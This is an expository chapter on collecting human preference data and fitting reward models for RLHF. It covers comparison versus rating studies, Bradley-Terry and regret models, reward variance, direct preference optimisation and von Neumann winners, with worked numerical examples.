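This is strong evidence that people no longer need to write the hints themselves, but weaker evidence that the problem of stating the goal is solved. Eureka chooses among its drafts using a measure of success that someone has already written for each task, such as how far a robot runs. It also works by fast trial and error, so it could overfit to a particular algorithm, as Booth's participants did. For a self-driving car, the measure of success would have to include how many completed trips are worth one crash. A language model can suggest a figure, but someone still has to check whether the people on the road would accept it.

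## Comparing against scoring: which people do better

For most annotators, the practical alternative to comparing clips or answers is scoring each one, not writing a reward function. Direct tests mostly find that people make fewer mistakes when they compare. But comparing saves less time than it appears to, and scores can contain information that comparisons lack.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

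Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran the most direct test in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* For each of seven tasks, they paid 100 people 20 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. They randomly assigned people either to type a number for every item, such as the share of a box that a circle filled, or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value.

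Five of the tasks had right answers. In the other two, people judged the quality of advertising taglines and the relevance of images to a search for "Internet", and the researchers measured how often they disagreed with one another.

To count errors the same way in both versions, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. If someone gave one circle 30% and the next 20%, that counted as picking the first. Equal scores counted as half an error.

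| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Misspelled words in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
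| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on every task, though the gap ranged from 2 points for taglines to 29 for city distances. People who typed in distances ordered them barely better than chance.

Information theory seems to imply that asking for comparisons can never beat asking for scores, which would rule out this result. Anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher, so scores contain the comparison and more. Processing data cannot add information about what the data describe, according to a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, so a comparison worked out from two scores cannot be more informative than the scores themselves.

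The theorem is correct, but it applies only to comparisons computed from the scores. A person comparing two circles looks at which is bigger, without estimating two percentages and subtracting one from the other. Their answer is new data with its own errors, which can be rarer than the errors in a comparison computed from scores.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reached a compatible result in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. They tested whether two sets of comparisons follow the same pattern, and found a statistically significant difference between comparisons people gave directly and those derived from people's ratings. This shows that the two kinds of judgment differ, but not which is better.

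### Time per answer

People who compared items also finished every task sooner, in some cases more than three times as fast. But they may have given fewer answers. Scoring ten photographs takes ten answers, while pairing them off takes only five.

The saving per answer therefore depends on how the items were paired. The table below shows the median times divided by the number of answers, under two assumptions about the pairing. In the first, each item appears in one pair. In the second, people compare each item with the next one in the list, so ten photographs give nine comparisons.

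| Task | Items | Seconds per comparison, one pair each | Seconds per comparison, each with the next | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 10 | 50.2 | 27.9 | 34.2 |
| Circles | 25 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Misspellings | 8 | 36.0 | 20.6 | 65.6 |
| Ages | 10 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Distances | 16 | 10.5 | 5.6 | 19.1 |
| Piano notes | 10 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 13.4 |
| Images | 20 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 9.3 |

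When each item appeared once, only the misspelling and distance tasks were much faster per answer with comparing than with scoring, and three of the other tasks were slower. When people compared neighbours in a list, comparing was faster for every task.

Scoring takes the most work in the misspelling and distance tasks. People had to count the mistakes in a paragraph to score it, but they could compare two paragraphs by skimming both and picking the one that looked worse. That would explain both the speed of the comparisons and their 40% error rate.

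### From single answers to an estimate

A choice between two items carries at most one bit of information and a score can carry several, so comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate. Shah's team tested the final estimates on three tasks. They drew five people at random from each version, combined their answers into an estimate for every item, compared the estimates with the truth, and repeated this 100 times.

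Comparisons recovered the order better than scores did in all three tasks. The paper's rank correlations convert to about 77% of pairs of city distances in the right order for comparisons, against 54% for scores. The figures were 76% against 65% for piano notes and 64% against 56% for misspellings.

Comparisons did less well on size. They roughly halved the squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330 for scores), but the difference was small for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and scores were very slightly ahead for misspellings (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons can recover sizes through how often people disagree, which the next section explains.

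There is also a theoretical result about when each method is more accurate. Suppose people give n answers, spread evenly over d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ² measures the noise in a single score. With comparisons, the error is also proportional to dσ²/n, but σ² measures the noise in a single comparison and the multiplier depends on how far apart the items are. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

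Doubling the number of answers halves the error with either method, so collecting more data won't change which one is better. That depends only on the noise per answer. The 2014 paper's upper and lower limits on the multiplier differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so we can't use the theory to work out how much less noisy comparisons need to be. It is more useful to follow the paper's practical advice and collect a few answers of both kinds on items where the truth is known, then measure the noise.

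### What the 2017 experiments tested

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* shows that comparisons can be enough to train an agent, though it is often cited as evidence that people compare better than they score. With 700 human labels per task, simulated robots learned nearly as well as they did from the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were mixed. Agents trained on human labels beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

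None of this tests comparing against scoring. The paper reports, as an observation from practice, that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot movements.

The researchers ran one test of the two kinds of label, using a synthetic oracle (a program with access to the true reward) instead of people. In one condition the oracle selected the clip with the higher total reward, and in the other it gave each clip's exact total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari the two kinds of label led to noticeably different results, but neither was consistently better.

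The likely reason is that rewards on the robot tasks vary a lot in size. The reward model learned from the totals by minimising squared error, which large numbers dominate. Suppose three clips have true totals of 2, 5 and 200. Predicting 210 for the third is only 5% off but adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 5 for the first and 2 for the second gets their order wrong but adds only 18. Training therefore mostly corrects errors on the large total. On Atari, the researchers had reduced every reward to roughly its sign, so the problem didn't arise.

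The data processing inequality does apply here, because the oracle computed its comparisons from the totals. The totals contained all the information in the comparisons and more, yet the reward model learned better from the comparisons. The inequality limits what the best possible method could do with the data, and fitting totals by squared error is not that method.

This is a good reason to train on comparisons, but it doesn't show that people find comparing easier than scoring. Unlike human raters, the oracle was not subject to fatigue or changing standards, and it could easily produce exact totals.

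### When ratings and choices disagree

For chatbots, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same responses, which came from a small language model called Alpaca-7B. Thirteen people rated single responses and 13 others compared pairs. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item, then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one that people chose. For 59% of the 500 pairs, the ratings and the comparison gave different results. (The paper's text gives 58%, which is the figure in its tables for a language model.)

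That sounds alarming, but the 59% includes every case in which one method produced a tie and the other didn't.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In 45% of pairs, one method had a tie and the other had a winner. In another 14%, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. So ties account for about three-quarters of the disagreement.

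Even so, the agreement is weak. When both methods picked a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The two sets of labels matched on 41% of pairs, but given how common each label is, unrelated labels would match on 33%.

Much of this may come from differences between people rather than between methods, since nobody gave both ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie. The result was 62.7%, and scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1%. By this measure, ratings agree with comparisons about as well as one annotator agrees with three others who also made comparisons. Combined answers from three people should be steadier than one person's, so the method probably has some effect, but it is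 much smaller than 59% suggests.

The researchers asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, people who compared two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the responses one at a time marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. In Hsee's experiments with programmers and dinner sets, seeing two options together similarly changed which qualities people noticed.

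In a third version, annotators saw both responses but rated each from 1 to 7. When these ratings were converted into comparisons, they disagreed with the ratings of responses seen alone on 58% of 500 pairs. Annotators gave ratings in both cases, so the difference between rating responses and picking a winner can't explain the disagreement. This result also fits the idea that seeing the second response matters more than the form of the answer.

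### Language models as judges

The same researchers also had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rate and compare responses. Its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs. Differences between people can't explain this inconsistency, since one model did both. Most of the disagreements again came from ties, and the ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses in only 9% of pairs.

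The model's instructions allowed it to choose only the first response or the second. The researchers showed it every pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie whenever it chose a different response the second time. This happened for 47% of pairs, about as often as if the model had been guessing. The human annotators showed no clear lean towards either position, choosing the first response in 32% of pairs and the second in 37%.

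These are 2023 models, and current ones are much better judges. Even then, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed less often, on 50% of pairs. It is still sensible to ask for each comparison twice, once in each order, but this makes comparing more expensive. Five responses to a prompt need five ratings, but they form ten pairs, which need 20 judgments in both orders. The researchers paid about 0.6 cents for each rating and 1.3 cents for each comparison.

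The extra cost may have been worth it. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Other people then compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| How the final answer was chosen | Win rate when people compared |
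|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% |
| By the model trained on ratings | 39.2% |
| By the model trained on comparisons | 45.1% |

When people instead rated the answers one at a time, training on ratings raised the win rate more, by 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for training on comparisons. Bansal's team concluded that each kind of test favours the kind of training that resembles it. But this 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much on 553 prompts. A safer reading is that training on comparisons did better on one test and about equally well on the other.

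It is harder to say which test matters more. Rating answers one at a time is closer to how users see them, and training on comparisons loses its advantage on that test.

### The case for scores

Many researchers distrust scores because people use scales differently. One reviewer's 6 may be another's 9. A common remedy is to keep only each reviewer's ranking of the items.

Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that reducing scores to rankings wastes information, even if all we know about each reviewer's scale is that better items get higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each get one of two papers at random. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so anyone relying on rankings can only guess which is better.

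Picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. If one reviewer is so generous that all their scores are above the other's, the paper they happen to get always wins, and it is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule can beat guessing in every case. They instead pick the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. One version uses the probability (1 + w)/2, where w = gap/(1 + gap).

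In their example, the worse paper would get 1 from the first reviewer and 6 from the second, and the better paper would get 5 and 8. There are two ways to assign them:

- The first reviewer gets the worse paper. The scores are 1 and 8, a gap of 7 in favour of the better paper, so w = 7/8 and the rule is right 94% of the time.
- The first reviewer gets the better paper. The scores are 5 and 6, a gap of 1 in favour of the worse paper, so w = 1/2 and the rule is right 25% of the time.

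On average, it is right 59% of the time. It always beats 50% because each reviewer would score the better paper higher than the worse one. If one assignment of papers to reviewers produces a score gap that favors the worse paper, the other assignment must produce a larger gap that favors the better paper.

Wang and Shah extend the result to choosing between two designs that different groups of people have scored, and to ranking many items when each reviewer scores a pair. When the reviewers happen to use the same scale, the rule is less accurate than following the higher score, because it sometimes favors the lower-scored item.

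The proof refutes the view that the numbers are worthless. It is much less relevant to whether an annotator should score or compare, because it assumes that people's scores always agree with their own rankings, an assumption that failed on Mechanical Turk. Wang and Shah acknowledge this and exclude quick crowd work, where comparing is often easier and faster. They have in mind jobs such as peer review, where people take time over each item. Paid annotation of chatbot answers falls somewhere between the two and gets closer to peer review as the answers get longer and the annotators more expert.

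### Rating clips of robots

Experiments also support ratings. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on labels such as "good" and "bad" for single clips. Their software sets the boundary between labels by how often each user gives each label, so strict and lenient users get different boundaries. If a user has called 30 of 100 clips good, the 30 clips with the highest predicted returns count as good, and training adjusts the reward model to make these match the user's 30 as closely as possible.

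Twenty people with no experience of the robots each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. Robots trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. People also found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and the researchers concluded that ratings are easier and more efficient. But each comparison shows two clips, so people got through 17.4 clips a minute when comparing, more than when rating. The ratings also had only two levels, and a scale from 1 to 7 might well have taken longer.

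When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, training worked better with three to seven rating levels than with two or eight. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single expert and three runs per setting. The groups in the main study were also small, with six or seven people per robot.

White and colleagues' best argument for ratings, which doesn't depend on speed, is that a comparison doesn't record whether both clips are bad. Training only on comparisons therefore gives a system no measure of how far it still is from what the user wants. Ratings, however, don't separate two clips that both count as good. The researchers suggest starting with ratings for a rough picture and using comparisons to refine it.

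### Using both

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCoRa, a method that learns from ratings and comparisons together. It treats a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary item of middling quality. It estimates the imaginary item's quality along with the quality of the real items, which puts ratings and comparisons on one scale.

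They tested it on simulated data with 100 items. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and every item mattered equally, ratings, comparisons and an even mix of the two performed similarly, with comparisons slightly ahead.

Mixing ratings and comparisons helped in a different set-up, where a comparison took three or eight times as much effort as a rating and accuracy on the best items counted for far more than accuracy on the rest. The software collected ratings first, then used the remaining budget mostly to compare items that looked good. In one version, the items belonged to five known groups. With a budget equal to the effort of 100,000 ratings, either kind of label alone reached a weighted correlation with the true scores of about 0.6, and a mix reached more than 0.9. It made little difference whether comparisons got 10% or 90% of the budget.

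Ratings are a quick way to weed out bad items, but separating the excellent ones requires comparisons, which take more effort. Fageot and colleagues give the example of videos about climate change. Anyone who knows the subject can quickly rate a denialist video as harmful, but deciding which of two good explainers to recommend takes more thought.

No people took part, however, and the researchers chose the relative costs and the noise. A budget of 100,000 would allow 1,000 ratings of every item, and they admit that asking one user to rate the same item repeatedly is unrealistic. The idea is sensible, but we don't know how large the gain would be with real annotators.

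### Long texts, near ties and many items

Viewing a second short clip takes almost no time, but with long answers, most of the work is reading. Suppose an answer takes a minute to read and five seconds to judge. A rating then takes 65 seconds, and a comparison of two new answers takes 125. But someone who has read four answers to the same prompt can compare all six pairs in another 30 seconds, for an average of 45 seconds per comparison, including reading time. Those six comparisons are partly redundant, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. The annotator also has to keep four long answers in mind at once.

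In the 2017 experiments, people needed a moment to understand what was happening in a clip, however short it was. The rest of their time rose roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this initial understanding no longer took up most of the time.

People are slow to compare two things that are nearly equal. In White's study, comparing took more than twice as long as rating for the running robot, mainly because many pairs of clips looked almost the same. Someone rating such clips avoids the difficulty by giving both the same label. In Bansal's data, ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, against 31% for comparisons. These ties save effort and lose little if a developer only wants to remove bad answers, since the order of two good ones hardly matters. But they lose useful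 information if the system already produces mostly good answers and still has to learn from the close calls.

With many items, comparing every pair takes too much work, but it isn't necessary. A hundred items need 100 scores but have 4,950 pairs. If each item is compared with ten others, there are only 500 comparisons, and Shah and colleagues found that a sparse but well-connected design like this can be about as efficient, per comparison, as covering every pair.

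The design has to connect the items well. Suppose annotators compare 50 answers with one another and another 50 with one another, but only one pair links the two groups. That pair alone determines how the groups line up, however carefully the annotators judge within each group. In the 2014 analysis, the limit on the total error then grows with the cube of the number of items instead of the square. A few ratings in each group would help, since even a rough scale gives the groups a common reference point.

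## Turning comparisons into a reward model

Comparisons record which responses won, but training a policy requires a score for every response, including those nobody has compared. Most developers get these scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the switch from reward labels to comparisons as the central step in RLHF.

### From votes to scores

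Suppose every response has a hidden strength, and the chance of a person preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength. If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, people choose A 75% of the time. A response's score r is the logarithm of its strength, so

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(r_A) gives the second, which is the logistic curve and depends only on the gap between the two scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The score gap equals the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. If A is preferred 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

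The model also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared, because the odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

To fit the scores, the software computes a loss for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

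It then adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. The last column below shows this average when three out of four annotators choose A.

| Score gap (A minus B) | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B | Average loss, three of four chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
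| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 1.02 |

The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where the predicted share equals the actual one. A larger gap fits the three votes for A slightly better but the vote for B much worse. The best gap is finite only because the annotators disagreed. If all four had chosen A, widening the gap would always have reduced the loss.

Most pairs in a real dataset get only one vote, so the reward model has no win share to match for each pair. But the model is a network that gives similar responses similar scores. If annotators reject the response with a factual error about 75% of the time when the two responses are otherwise similar, the network will learn to subtract roughly 1.1 from a response's score for such an error.

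To build a reward model for a chatbot, developers usually copy the language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. The 2017 researchers added up a clip's rewards without discounting later steps, and they counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

### What the votes can't determine

Scores of 1 and 0.5 predict that 62% of people will choose the first response, and so do scores of 101 and 100.5. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that adding a separate constant for each prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, since a policy only ever chooses among responses to the prompt it has received. (It does mean that the scores can't settle trade-offs between prompts, which the next section discusses.)

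An unknown constant is a bigger problem when the reward model scores single steps. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds the same total to any two clips of equal length, so comparing such clips can't reveal it. But if a van gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches its destination, adding 2 changes that to +1, and the best policy is never to arrive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that the standard method performed catastrophically in grid worlds of this kind unless they corrected for the problem. They suspect this problem partly explains why researchers so often make every run the same length.

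The scale of the scores depends on assumptions about people's mistakes. Doubling every score changes no prediction if the assumed noise in annotators' choices also doubles. The 2017 researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted share can never exceed 95%, and a 75% share implies a reward gap of 1.25 instead of 1.1, a 14% increase from the same votes.

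Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. If mistakes follow the logistic curve exactly, an unlimited number of comparisons between clips of every length, including empty ones, determines the reward for every possible step. If people never make mistakes, the same comparisons give little more than a ranking of the clips. Potential-based shaping remains undetectable when people compare whole runs instead of clips, even if the noise follows the curve. The researchers stress that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

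*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that assuming the wrong curve can give the wrong scores. Suppose people prefer the best of three outcomes to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another curve, which is straight near zero and flatter further out, fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

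Suppose an agent can take the middle outcome or a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth −0.02 on the first set of scores, so the agent should refuse it, but 0.005 on the second, so the agent should accept. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, but then the agent should refuse under both sets of scores.) The disagreement here is narrow, since the gamble breaks even at 62% with the first curve and 60% with the second, but nobody knows how close real annotators are to the logistic curve.

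### Using the scores

Developers usually normalise the scores, because their position and scale are partly arbitrary. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) shifted and rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. It normalised each predictor's rewards separately before averaging them, so a predictor with unusually large numbers couldn't dominate. For language models, developers often shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 for one prompt and −1, 0 and 1 for another then become identical. Normalising makes the scores easier to use, but it adds no information about what people want.

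Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 50 and 900.

Policy training also depends on the size of the scores. The usual goal is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the average of log(π/π₀), where π is the new probability of a response and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The best policy is then

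π(response) = π₀(response) × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.1. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better one 3 times the probability of the other. Doubling the scores makes this 9 times, and so does halving β. With β = 0.1, it is about 59,000 times. An arbitrary scale therefore affects how far the model moves from its starting point, unless the developer adjusts β to compensate.

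### Accurate but slow

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow.

Training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Suppose a policy mostly writes three kinds of answer, equally often, and the reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, with gibberish at −1. Even if this order is perfect, the training signal is weak, because the policy almost never writes gibberish and its other answers score about the same. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for those answers would preserve the order and give a much stronger signal.

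Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a model's response scores from their mean. It is 900 times as large for the second set of scores as for the first. They prove a minimum training time proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 also raises the variance, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

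To test the theory, the researchers trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. An existing reward model stood in for human judgment, which let them measure the "true" reward. They also built a version of that model that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
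|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned only from responses in an existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The last of these raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is usually unhelpful.

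Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall as the policy exploited the reward model's mistakes. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance for every language model tested was also inaccurate. Training with it raised its scores the most, but the true reward didn't rise accordingly. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted early progress, with a correlation of 0.94. Developers should therefore measure both on responses from the model about to be trained, because a reward model that separates one language model's answers well may barely separate another's.

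### What people report when they compare clips

The standard summed-reward model considers only the rewards within each clip, but the earlier example of the plate left hanging over the edge of a table suggests that people also look ahead. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a quantity called regret. When actions have predictable results,

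regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best return available from a situation. The same logistic curve then gives the chance of choosing one clip over another, using the difference in regret instead of the difference in total reward.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends three steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second ends seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip, which is surely closer to what people would do.

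When chance is involved, regret in the regret model is measured from each action's expected result. A driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side and meets nobody loses no reward, but the decision still has high regret.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues created a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. People on Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

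On comparisons held out from fitting, random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 54% and 57%. The regret model was better, but neither was close to perfect.

The regret model also needed less data than the summed-reward model. When the researchers split the preferences into sets of about 18 to 90, it more often produced a reward function that led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than driving at random.

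Comparing clips by regret also solves the problem of the unknown constant, because changing the van's reward from −1 to 1 per step changes which actions are best, and therefore which clips have low regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, even when people make no mistakes, because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal.

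However, the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful when the task is difficult. It is also harder to fit, because V depends on the reward function, which is still being learned. Each change to the rewards changes the best policy, so the researchers had to approximate V using a set of policies prepared in advance.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers could ask people to judge clips in the way the model assumes, instead of finding a model that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (last revised in April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the same delivery game. They wanted to change how people turned their goals into choices without changing the goals.

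In the first experiment, some people saw each clip's total reward and others saw its regret. Compared with a control group, both groups' preferences moved closer to the model that used the number they saw. Each group had about 40 people, and both effects were statistically significant. Showing people these numbers isn't possible in practice, since calculating either one requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

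The researchers then taught people to calculate either total reward or regret. This also worked in the delivery game, with ten people in each group. But when people learned the method there and then judged clips from a different game, only those trained on total reward changed their answers significantly. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained on total reward.

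The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards the summed-reward model by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect in the other direction, which could have been chance. Each group had only nine people.

Training people to answer as the model assumes didn't always produce better reward functions. In the delivery game, the summed-reward model predicted the answers of people trained to judge total reward well, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to worse driving than the ones learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that total rewards leave out. Asking people about good decisions may therefore work better, even though their answers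 are harder to model.

This matters less for chatbots that give one response at a time, because treating the whole response as a single step largely removes the difference between the two models. It matters more when people compare segments of a longer task, such as the first ten actions a system takes to book a trip.

### Direct preference optimisation

To train a policy without a separate reward model, Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy given above and solve it for the reward:

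r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z

So any policy can be read as a reward function. A response has a high implied reward if the policy makes it much more likely than the starting model did. The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r_A − r_B = β [log(π_A/π₀_A) − log(π_B/π₀_B)]

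Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities. The policy can then be trained on the labelled pairs much as a reward model would be.

For example, suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 2% and B 4%, and training swaps the two. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The ratio π/π₀ is then 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so with β = 1 the implied gap is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.4, and the implied chance that a person prefers A is 80%. With β = 0.1, the same change implies a gap of only 0.14 and a chance of 53%, so fitting an 80% win share would require a much larger change in the policy.

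Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the implied reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The method still assumes that each response has a single score, so, like an ordinary reward model, it can't represent cyclic preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the policy.

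The main advantage of direct preference optimization (DPO) is its simplicity. In 2023 experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training. Its main disadvantage is that the set of comparisons is normally fixed, so the policy's responses gradually become less like the ones people judged.

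*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) combines the two approaches. It generates new pairs of responses, scores them with a reward model, and trains the policy until the reward gap it implies matches the gap in scores. The constant for each prompt cancels here too, but the policy learns from the size of each gap as well as from which response scored higher. REBEL did better than direct preference optimisation at language tasks, but it again requires a reward model.

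### Doing without a single score

A pairwise preference model takes two responses and predicts the chance that people prefer the first. It doesn't score each response separately, so it can represent cycles. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that about 53% of people prefer A to C, but only 30% do.

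When every response loses to some other response, it isn't obvious what the policy should aim for. Wang and colleagues aim for the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. It may have to choose among responses at random. The idea comes from game theory, with a game in which two players each submit a response and the one people prefer wins. If both players use a von Neumann winner, neither can do better by changing their policy.

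In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. Against an opponent who always gives A, it wins

1/7 × 50% + 2/7 × 10% + 4/7 × 70% = 50%

and it also wins exactly half the time against B or C. Average win rates give a different answer. A wins 60% of its comparisons against the other two responses, C wins 55% and B wins 35%, so A looks best. But an opponent who knew that the policy always gave A could give C and win 70% of the time.

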